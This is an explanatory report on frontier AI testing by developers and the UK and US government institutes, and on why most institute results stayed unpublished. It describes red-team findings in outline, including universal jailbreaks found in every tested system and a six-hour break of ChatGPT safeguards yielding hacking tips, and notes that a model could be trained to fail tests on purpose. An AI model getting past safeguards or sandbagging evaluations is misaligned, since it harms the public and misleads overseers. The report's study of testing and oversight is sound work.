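# Why public evidence of frontier AI risk came mostly from developers rather than government testers

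## Who tests frontier AI models, and who reports the results?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 they include the models behind Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Developers, the companies that train these models, test each new one for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Since November 2023 the British and American governments have each run an institute that does similar tests, often before the public can use the model. A few private organisations also do such tests.

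Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the government set up the institute because most testing of the most advanced systems happened inside the leading AI companies, and neither governments nor any other outsiders could verify the results. Three years later, the public still gets much of its evidence about the dangers of frontier models from the companies that build them. This is partly because outside testers usually need the developer's help to run a test properly, and they have no duty to publish a test just because they ran it.

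### How testers measure a dangerous ability

Hacking is the simplest example. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute wrote towards the end of its first year, describes a format called "capture the flag". The tester hides a "flag", typically a short string of text, in a target computer system, and the model has to find it. The model might have to spot a flaw in a website, use it to log in, and then work out the password to a second machine. The tester connects the model to software that lets it type commands, read the output and try again. Scoring is automatic because it only requires checking whether the model returned the right string.

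Suppose a tester has 40 such tasks, ranging from beginners' exercises to work that would take a professional days, and a model solves 22 of them. A score of 55% is hard to interpret on its own, so the tester gives the same tasks to human security experts. If the experts solve 24, the model is roughly at their level on this kind of work, and a criminal who can use it has something like an expert's help at any hour. The model's score is less alarming if the experts solve all 40.

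The human experts' result needs as much scrutiny as the model's. It depends on how long the experts had, whether they could use the internet and whether they had any incentive to try hard. The AI Security Institute lists all three as open design questions. The institute also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor score in one area is little evidence that the model would do poorly in others.

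Testers can also compare models with each other. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with enough computing power can test it without asking the developer. A closed model stays on servers the developer controls, and outsiders can only send it requests and read the replies.

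Other dangers, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic, are harder to measure because testing them directly would be irresponsible. Testers use indirect tests instead. They mark the model's answers to written questions against experts' rubrics, or have a specialist spend long sessions trying to get dangerous help from the model (red teaming). The most demanding method is the human uplift study, which measures whether people do better at a harmless but relevant task with the AI than with existing tools such as internet search. In every case, testers have to infer the real danger from an indirect test, and the inference can be wrong.

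A low score can also mean that the tester did not try hard enough, so it is safest to read most scores as a lower bound on a model's abilities. Better prompts, extra software tools or a little more training may bring out abilities that a first attempt missed. The UK institute admitted in *Early lessons* that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be getting close to what a well-motivated attacker might achieve.

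### Early access and missing safeguards

Developers use training, filters and monitoring to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. These safeguards make it harder to test what the model can do. If a tester asks for a working attack on a piece of software and the model declines, the tester learns something about the safeguards but not whether the model could write the attack. That ability still matters, because a determined attacker may find a way around the refusal.

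Testers need to find out what a model can do without safeguards and how much work it takes to get past them. To test the safeguards, they need the same ones that ordinary users will encounter. To test what the model can do without safeguards, they must either break them or get a version without them. If the model is closed, only the developer can supply that version. The US institute's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow developers to hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

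Pre-deployment testing takes place before a developer releases a model to the public, when the developer can still fix a weak safeguard, restrict access to the model, or delay the release. After release, attackers can look for the same weaknesses as testers, and if the model is open-weight, the developer cannot recall the copies.

The drawback is that the testing is rushed. *Early lessons* set out three levels of effort. A light, automated round takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. A standard round, with some manual work, takes one to two weeks, and a deep round with full expert red teaming can take several weeks. The institute described these levels as an ideal it was still working towards. A statement that somebody "tested" a model before launch could refer to any of the three.

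### The testers and where their results appear

Developers have the most access to their models. They can test a model during training, with or without safeguards, for as long as they are willing to delay the launch. They publish the results mainly in a system card (some companies say "model card"), a report issued with a new model that describes its abilities, risks and safety tests. The developer chooses which tests to include and how to word the findings. It may also summarise tests by outsiders, so a government's finding can reach the public in a company's words.

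Government institutes depend on developers for early access to closed models, but they can draw on secret information that the companies lack about weapons and the people trying to get them. The UK institute's founding paper argued that for this reason only governments could run tests on matters of national security. *Early lessons* adds that an independent tester has no commercial interest in which risks it examines. The institutes publish some results as reports or posts on their own websites, and occasionally in academic journals, as the AI Security Institute did in *Science* with a study of how AI models persuade people.

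Private outside evaluators are non-government organisations that test models they did not build. Two of the best known are METR, an American non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests for deceptive behaviour. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count Apollo among the firms that grew up around the UK institute. These evaluators also need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Their findings appear in their own reports, the developer's system card, or both.

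University researchers also publish papers on dangerous abilities, mostly in models that are already public. This makes their work easier to repeat, but it often appears after the developer has moved on to a newer model.

### The British and American institutes

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the first international summit on AI safety, and called it the first state-backed organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up the department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. Before the move, the institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, reported having more than 100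 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing.

The institute took its present name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025, and its emphasis changed at the same time. Its founding paper had listed biased outputs and damage to democratic institutions among the things to test for, along with weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of human control. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* describes a remit centred on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team to study criminal misuse alongside the Home Office. In practice, the institute's work has stayed broader than that, and it still studies how AI systems influence people and whether they might evade human control.

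The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month as the British one and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It has changed its name twice. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had long served as a cover for "censorship and regulations", as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported, but he still wanted the centre to evaluate AI systems and keep them secure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the core mission in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement MacKenzie published for the group.

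The second change came in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists several jobs for the centre. The centre leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It assesses American and adversaries' systems, and checks the adversaries' systems for hidden malicious behaviour. But it is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government, and it must guard American technology against "burdensome and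 unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The UK institute has no comparable duty to promote its country's AI companies.

Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model. The British founding paper stated that the institute was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. In November 2024 its leaders wrote that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, but two years later that had not happened. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026 that the British institute gets early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others under voluntary agreements. The American agreements are also voluntary.

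This arrangement is easily disrupted. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their reviews. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute regained access after 17 days. In the meantime, it had no legal basis for demanding access.

### Testing a model and publishing the result

A government institute that tests a model can share its findings with the developer and ministers without publishing them. The British institute's founding paper leaned towards openness. It used the phrase "publicly accountable evaluations" and promised to make the institute's work available to the world. But it also promised only to share findings "appropriately", which gave the institute wide discretion over what to release.

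*Our First Year*, by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reports that the institute had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary but could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. *Early lessons*, from about the same time, mentions published results for four models. The two counts may cover slightly different periods or kinds of test, so they do not give an exact publication rate, but the gap is wide. In the United States, Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* repeats a NIST figure of more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026. Some of these were of unreleased models, which usually have no system card.

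Sometimes the UK government will not confirm that a test took place. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the UK institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

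In 2024, an earlier Commons committee asked the institute to disclose which models it had tested before release, summarise the results, and say whether it had requested changes, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. That is a sensible minimum, because without the results and any requests for changes, a reader who learns that a government tested a model cannot tell whether the tests produced an adverse finding, meaning a dangerous ability, a harmful behaviour or a weak safeguard.

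A House of Lords exchange in June 2026 shows that a finding can be raised in public and still leave much unsettled. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, one peer said that the UK institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer said the weaknesses included some that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. Judging whether the release was reckless would require knowing how much skill and time the attacks took, and whether Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses first.

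Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute's tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model. When news of a government test does become public, it may well come from the company. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* noted that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described how the British and American institutes had probed their safeguards. The UK institute had posted its own update on the work some weeks earlier, so readers could compare the accounts, which they can't do when only the developer reports on a test.

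## How much of the public record did developers write?

Developers wrote most of what the public could read about a closed frontier model's dangers on the day of its release, but much less of what appeared later. On some subjects, such as bias, outsiders have done broader and more careful work than developers. Each available count covers only part of the record and depends heavily on where the researchers looked.

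### Who ran the tests in system cards

The closest thing to a direct measurement is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models, and identifies the organisation that carried out each one and that organisation's funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, or about 353, and other organisations did the remaining 166 or so.

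That is about seven evaluations per card. The longest system cards describe dozens of tests, so either many of the 75 cards were short or the study grouped related tests together. The 68% counts every entry equally, whether it is a computer-marked quiz that takes an afternoon or three weeks of red teaming by specialists, so it is a poor guide to the developers' share of the effort.

Counting only the evaluations cited in system cards also favours developers, who decide what goes into the cards and usually publish them at launch. The count leaves out any government report that no card cites and any academic paper that appears six months later. Suppose a card cites five evaluations by the developer and two by outsiders, and outsiders publish ten more studies of the model over the following year. The developer's share of the evidence is 71% if only the card is counted, but 29% if the later studies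 are included.

On the other hand, system cards leave out any tests that developers ran but did not publish, so the developers' share of all testing could be higher than 68%.

The system card is still the right place to look for people who have to decide at launch whether to use a new model or object to its release, because they often have little else to go on. But a reader who reads only the card gets only the developer's summary of the outsiders' tests.

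The outside evaluators in these cards are also less independent than they may appear. The same few organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Much of the funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and the study found it more concentrated than would be expected by chance. The study covered only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be others.

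Shared funding can narrow what anyone tests for, though it does not make a result wrong. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has pointed out that the British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release using LAB-Bench and Cybench, collections of biology and hacking tasks that it had helped to fund. Its choice of which tasks to fund therefore affected what two governments measured.

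Access also limits independent evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that such evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, because they control the terms. If so, some of the 166 outside evaluations exist because a developer agreed to them.

### Tests run and results published

The two government institutes ran many more tests than they reported. By mid-November 2024, the British institute had tested 16 models in its first year, according to Hersey (2024) in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*.

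At least three of the 16 tests took place before the model's public launch, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed two of these in the documents they issued with o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody had reported the third, a test of Google's Gemini Ultra, until three people with knowledge of it spoke to TIME. Two of them said the test had found no significant risks beyond those already known.

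The UK institute released its first results in May 2024. They covered five models (*Early lessons* counts four), which the institute called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). The release did not make clear which companies' models these were, or whether the institute had tested the latest versions. Readers got some idea of what leading models could do in spring 2024, but customers could not use the results to choose between products, and journalists could not ask the company responsible about a finding.

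Beaumont (2025), the AI Security Institute's director, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that the total had passed 30 models by the end of 2025. The institute acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had so far "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies". The full *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, drew on two years of testing. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) describes it as the institute's first public overview of how the most advanced systems are evolving.

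That report pools results from many models, so readers can learn a good deal from it about the field but little about any one product. In one comparison, getting past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse took an expert about 40 times as much effort as getting past another's. The two systems came out six months apart, and the institute named neither developer. It also reported finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. That finding is informative even without names because it applies to every developer whose safeguards the institute examined.

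NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement of 5 May 2026, gives the American figure of more than 40 evaluations. This is the number completed, though some secondary sites wrongly gave it as the number published. NIST's list of the US institute's publications is mostly guidance, research on methods, and announcements, but it includes seven reports on particular models. An eighth report, on the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, is on NIST's website but missing from the list, so eight is best treated as a minimum. At most five of the eight had appeared by the May announcement.

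Two of the eight reports cover American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which NIST and the UK institute tested together in 2024. The other six cover models from Chinese companies. NIST published two of these in 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. In 2026 the US institute evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Digital Watch covered in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and then GLM-5.2, in an assessment that NIST (2026) released on 17 July. A joint report with the UK institute on Kimi K3 followed six days later, and a report on GLM-5.3 came after that model's release in August.

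The table shows these reports alongside the number of tests. It leaves out system cards, updates on safeguards work, and research papers that name models only in passing. Joint reports appear under both institutes.

| Institute and year | Tests run (running total) | Named US models | Unnamed models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2024 | 16 models by November | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (both joint) | Five models under colour names | None known |
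| UK, 2025 | More than 30 models by December | None known | Pooled results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* | None known |
| UK, 2026 | No total known | At least Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | None known | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 (joint) |
| US, 2024 | No total known | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (both joint) | None known | None known |
| US, 2025 | No total known | None known | None known | Several DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking |
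| US, 2026 | More than 40 evaluations by May | None known | None known | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 (joint), GLM-5.3 |

Dividing five reports by 40 evaluations does not give a publication rate, because one report can contain results for several models. The UK institute counts models, while the US institute counts evaluations. The page on Kimi K2 Thinking gives scores for seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 as comparisons. If NIST counted each of those as a separate evaluation, it published a larger fraction of its work than the number of reports suggests. NIST's total also includes tests done after release. Even with generous allowances for these differences, most of the work on American models stayed private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, described public reporting on government-led assessments as uncommon and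 limited, which is consistent with these figures.

The US institute has not published a report devoted to an American model since the pair from 2024. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had directed the institute to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) described it as having stopped publishing its research. Neither account fits NIST's list exactly, since three reports on Chinese models came out after June and the list has since gained a draft guide to evaluation methods.

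### What outsiders published

Academics, private evaluators and others have published a great deal. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* drew on 449 outside reports. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 183 sources published after the models' release. Third parties alone wrote 152 of them and developers alone wrote 13. In the other 18, a developer reported on both its own model and other companies' models.

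So outsiders alone produced 83% of this sample, whereas developers ran 68% of the evaluations in the system cards. The two figures are compatible because they come from different sources. Reuel and colleagues first gathered developers' release reports for 186 models, then searched separately for later work. They mostly limited outside papers to peer-reviewed work from 2024 or later, and they added leaderboards, which publicly rank models by test score. A wider search would have found more outside work. The 2026 version of *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* has 248 third-party sources and the same 186 release reports.

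Reuel and colleagues scored the quality of each source's reporting on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour behind data and content moderation. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Third-party reporting was broader and more rigorous on bias, harmful content and unequal performance, so the public did not depend mainly on developers for evidence on these subjects.

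However, none of the seven is a test of whether a model can help with a cyber-attack or a biological weapon. Reuel and colleagues looked at reports that the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research produced in cooperation with developers, but left them out of the numbers because they mostly covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. The study is therefore weak evidence against the claim that developers dominated the record on severe dangers.

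The record differs by subject, perhaps because outsiders do best where ordinary access to a model is enough. A researcher can look for bias by sending ordinary questions to a public model and comparing the answers. Testing how much a closed model could help someone make a pathogen requires specialists, secure handling of the answers, and often a version of the model without safeguards.

Only the developer can report with authority on where its training data came from, what the training cost, or who moderated the content. If it doesn't disclose this information, outside testing can't supply it. In interviews, developers told Reuel and colleagues that such disclosures often had low priority unless they helped to get a product adopted or a regulator required them.

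### Where the developers' share was largest

The claim that public evidence came mostly from developers is strongest for severe dangers in closed American models, at or before launch, from 2023 to 2025. It is weaker for Chinese open-weight models, for social impacts, and for anything outsiders could study after release.

The public record depends most clearly on developers when a model is unreleased. The US institute had tested some unreleased models by May 2026, but all eight of its published reports cover released ones. If a developer lets the government test a model, then decides not to release it and issues no system card, the public may learn of a dangerous ability only if the company chooses to disclose it.

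Developers "frequently" give the US institute versions of their models without safeguards, according to NIST, but the institute has published few results from testing them. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is an important exception. To judge how far the Chinese model lagged, the UK and US institutes also tested closed American models with their safeguards switched off. In a simulated attack on a company network, the most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, against 17 for Kimi K3. This is a government finding about a dangerous ability in American models, although it appeared in a report on a Chinese model and the 28.5 figure is an average across several systems.

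The answer also depends on the period. Before 2026, the two joint reports of 2024 were the only government reports devoted to named American models. Then the UK's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, on a model that Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026. The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* covered those results. Readers could now compare what the two developers wrote about their models' hacking abilities with a government's measurements, but they could not do this for biological weapons, because both sets of results were about hacking.

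## Why did the institutes keep most of their results to themselves?

Officials have given two main reasons for withholding results: the results contain developers' commercial secrets, and some of the material could help an attacker. These are good reasons to withhold the details of a test, but weaker reasons to withhold a headline result about a model that is already on sale. No known rule required the institutes to publish, and they relied on developers' goodwill for early access. That probably made them more cautious, but this is an inference, as neither institute is known to have said publicly that it held back a result to keep a company's cooperation.

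### What governments and developers agreed

On 2 November 2023, at the AI safety summit in Bletchley Park, ten countries and the European Union agreed to work with ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, on testing the next generation of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's summary of the session, describes a "shared ambition" and contains no binding duties. Governments planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be available, if they could do so safely. They also wanted to support public trust in AI safety, but they did not promise to publish any results. The companies did not commit to handing over any particular model.

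TIME's 2024 profile *Geoffrey Irving*, about one of the UK institute's research directors, described the companies' promises of early access as voluntary and non-binding. In February of that year, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as the UK institute was then called, wrote in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. The policy set no deadline and let the institute decide how large that portion would be.

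The US institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that provided for access to its major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute, working closely with its British counterpart, also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memorandums were not legally binding.

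Those terms have since changed. When NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. It did not say which terms had changed. It did disclose that the agreements allow testing in classified environments and that evaluators from across the government may take part. The agreements also support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements.

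The texts of the 2024 memorandums and the 2026 agreements do not appear to be public, and neither announcement mentions publishing results. Outsiders therefore do not know whether a developer may read a report before publication, ask for cuts, or block it. They also do not know what happens to a finding about a model that never goes on sale. The 2024 memorandums cannot have ruled out publication entirely, because the two institutes published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before the end of that year, but the memorandums may have required the developers' consent.

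The most detailed public account of the British institute's working terms with developers is a list of what the institute wanted. The AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons* that good testing needs a version of the model without safeguards, the ability to train that model further, and regular discussions with the company's own evaluators. It also wanted protections, such as a guarantee that the developer would not log its tests. Without that guarantee, a developer could read the institute's questions on its own servers and train the next model to handle them. The institute did not say which developers had agreed to which requests.

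### From a test to a published result

In spring 2026 the UK institute's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Several people can keep a finding like this from the public. The institutes have described the early steps between a finding and its publication in some detail but the later ones only in outline, so the order of the final checks given here is partly a reconstruction.

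The developer first decides whether to allow a test, and it can refuse access or supply the model too late for a proper one. If it agrees, the UK institute gives the company one code name and the test another, and shares information only with a named list of staff. Few people in government will then know about the test, so few can press for its results to be published.

The testers then run experiments they designed in advance. The institute drafts and reviews its report before the model arrives, so staff mainly have to add the results. At this stage the institute's own research leaders can hold back a result because the evidence is thin. For example, the institute uses quick automated tests to decide what to test more closely, and it warned in *Early lessons* against drawing strong conclusions from those tests alone.

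Next, the institute reports to the developer, ideally before launch. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times. The developer may not learn everything. In 2024 the institute was still working out how to tell companies about findings that bear on national security. A developer can ask the institute not to publish a finding it dislikes, but the terms that determine whether the institute must agree are not public.

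Someone then has to check the draft for trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The UK institute answers to ministers and works with Britain's national security agencies, which may object to a passage. In the United States, officials from other agencies may have joined the test, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. If the test used classified material, the US institute cannot publish that material until an official with the power to declassify it agrees. Political leaders can also stop all publication, as the Trump administration reportedly did in June 2026.

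Even a finding that gets through may stay inside government. Otherwise it may appear in a report by the institute, in the developer's system card or, occasionally, in the press. For example, newspaper readers learned about the six-hour attack because the institute gave a reporter access to its staff.

### What disclosure law protects

Officials can face legal trouble for publishing a company's secrets, but withholding them carries little risk. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. The penalties include a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. An employee who is unsure whether a paragraph contains a trade secret therefore has a strong personal reason to cut it.

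Freedom of information laws let the public request government records, and they list exemptions under which an agency may refuse. These exemptions generally do not forbid an agency to publish something on its own initiative. The table shows the rules most likely to matter for a test of an AI model.

| Rule | What it protects | Does the public interest count? |
|---|---|---|
| US Trade Secrets Act | Trade secrets and other confidential business information that officials learn through their work | No |
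| US Freedom of Information Act, exemption 1 | Properly classified national security information | No |
| US Freedom of Information Act, exemption 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government | No |
| UK Freedom of Information Act, section 24 | Information that officials must withhold to safeguard national security | Yes, officials must weigh it |
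| UK Freedom of Information Act, section 41 | Information from an outside party that could sue for breach of confidence if it came out | Indirectly, as a defence to the breach |
| UK Freedom of Information Act, section 43 | Trade secrets, and information likely to harm someone's commercial interests | Yes, officials must weigh it |

Suppose a draft report describes how the developer's filter decides which requests to block and gives the number of hacking tasks the model completed. The developer supplied the filter details in confidence, so exemption 4 and section 41 both fit them well. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that information counts as confidential at least where the company normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. An access agreement that promises confidentiality may therefore strengthen the legal case for refusing a later request for those details.

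The second fact is harder to classify because the government produced it. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled for Bloomberg against the Federal Reserve, holding that the central bank had not "obtained" from borrowers the records it had generated itself about their loans. By the same reasoning, exemption 4 may not cover a score that the US institute measured, unless the score would reveal something the developer had supplied. The Trade Secrets Act is broader and covers what officials learn from their own examinations. But a score is hard to call secret once the model is on sale, since any customer with similar tasks could measure it. A score from a version without safeguards is easier to call secret, because customers never get that version.

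American law also lets an agency sign a cooperative research and development agreement with an outside partner, under which it can keep commercially sensitive results private for up to five years, including results the government produced. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced that the US institute had signed one in March 2026 with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing data without exposing it. NIST called its 2024 deals with developers memorandums of understanding, but it has not said what legal form its 2026 deals with them take.

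In Britain, section 43 could cover a score, whoever produced it, if publication would be likely to damage the developer's business. Officials would then have to weigh that damage against the public's interest in knowing about a danger. The Information Commissioner's Office handles complaints about refused requests. Its closest recent ruling on AI tests, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), allowed the Home Office to withhold evaluations of AI tools it had tried out for processing asylum claims. The Home Office relied on section 41 and a separate exemption for policy-making. It was assessing tools for its own use, so the ruling is only a rough guide to how a request for the institute's results would be decided.

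An earlier decision, the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), concerned an unrelated request to the department that then housed the institute. The department had cited national security in refusing a request for information about the 2024 general election. The ICO did not uphold the complaint, but the department released some of the information during the investigation, so challenging a refusal can lead to disclosure even when the challenge fails.

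An American lawsuit shows how broadly the government reads its exemptions. In August 2026 the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, asked four federal bodies for the new "voluntary" framework under which the government reviews AI models before release. The group sued on 1 September, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for all four, withheld all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It did so despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

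The government cited exemption 1 for the framework, a seven-page document. Yet one of the group's lawyers said in a sworn statement that the White House had reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified (El-Mallawany, 2026, *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*). An agency can classify a document after someone requests it, so the two positions may be compatible. For 28 other records, nearly all emails to AI companies, the government cited exemption 4 among other exemptions. It argued that the emails named organisations drawn from companies' confidential customer lists. Officials can therefore withhold a document they wrote themselves because it contains information a company gave them.

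None of the 30 records is described as a test result, and Protect Democracy sent its Commerce Department request to the export-control bureau, not to the US institute. The case therefore does not settle whether the exemptions would cover the institute's findings. Delay would also make a successful request less useful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reported that the US Department of Education took 171 days on average to complete a simple request, by which time a developer may well have replaced the model.

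Much of this law matters less if the developer agrees to publication, because consent removes most of the risk of breaching a confidence. Developers therefore have considerable influence over what is published, even if no agreement gives them a formal veto.

### Commercial secrets

In January 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan refused to give a running commentary on tests, citing "commercial and security sensitivities" in an answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament. He added that the UK institute aims to publish where those sensitivities allow.

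The commercial concern is clearest before a launch, when rivals could learn from published results that a new model exists, when it will appear and what it can do. In the institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suggested that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" between companies, since competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what they can tell each other. Companies would not trust the institute in that role if it revealed their plans.

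This explains silence about unreleased models but not continued silence after launch, when rivals can buy access and run their own tests. It also fits poorly with the results the UK institute released in May 2024, which identified five models only by the names of colours. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) described them as publicly available models that it had tested in April, so the institute cannot have withheld their names to protect an unreleased product. It may have wanted to avoid a public ranking based on early methods, or to avoid embarrassing the companies, but the report gives no explanation.

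The same report mentioned that the institute had tested a frontier model before release and promised to share more about such work "in due course", without giving a date.

### Results that could help attackers

Ilott and Leung gave security as the reason for withholding results, which they wrote "often contain sensitive material". A successful attack on a model's safeguards is the clearest example. If the institute published the prompts that made a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax, anyone could copy them. The institute's work on how an attack might unfold can also draw on secret information about particular criminals or states.

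Even a model's name can be sensitive for a while. The New York Times watched testers extract anthrax instructions from an AI system and agreed not to name the system. If a product with weaker safeguards than the others is named, attackers know where to start. The risk should shrink once the developer has fixed the weakness, although similar attacks may work on other models.

Secrecy also protects the tests from developers. The AI Safety Institute wrote in 2024 that it kept details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A developer that had seen all 40 tasks in a hacking test could train its model on the answers, or train it to fail on purpose, and the score would then be a poor measure of the model's ability. The AI Security Institute wrote in a later research agenda that its work was too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods.

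These are persuasive reasons to withhold prompts, test questions and intelligence, but less persuasive reasons to withhold a total score or a statement that safeguards failed. The UK institute has published results of this kind from the beginning. In a February 2024 paper, it reported that users had broken a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts, and that more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. It also reported that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years. Neither result included instructions that an attacker could follow. The institute could have published many more results at this level of detail without revealing how it got them.

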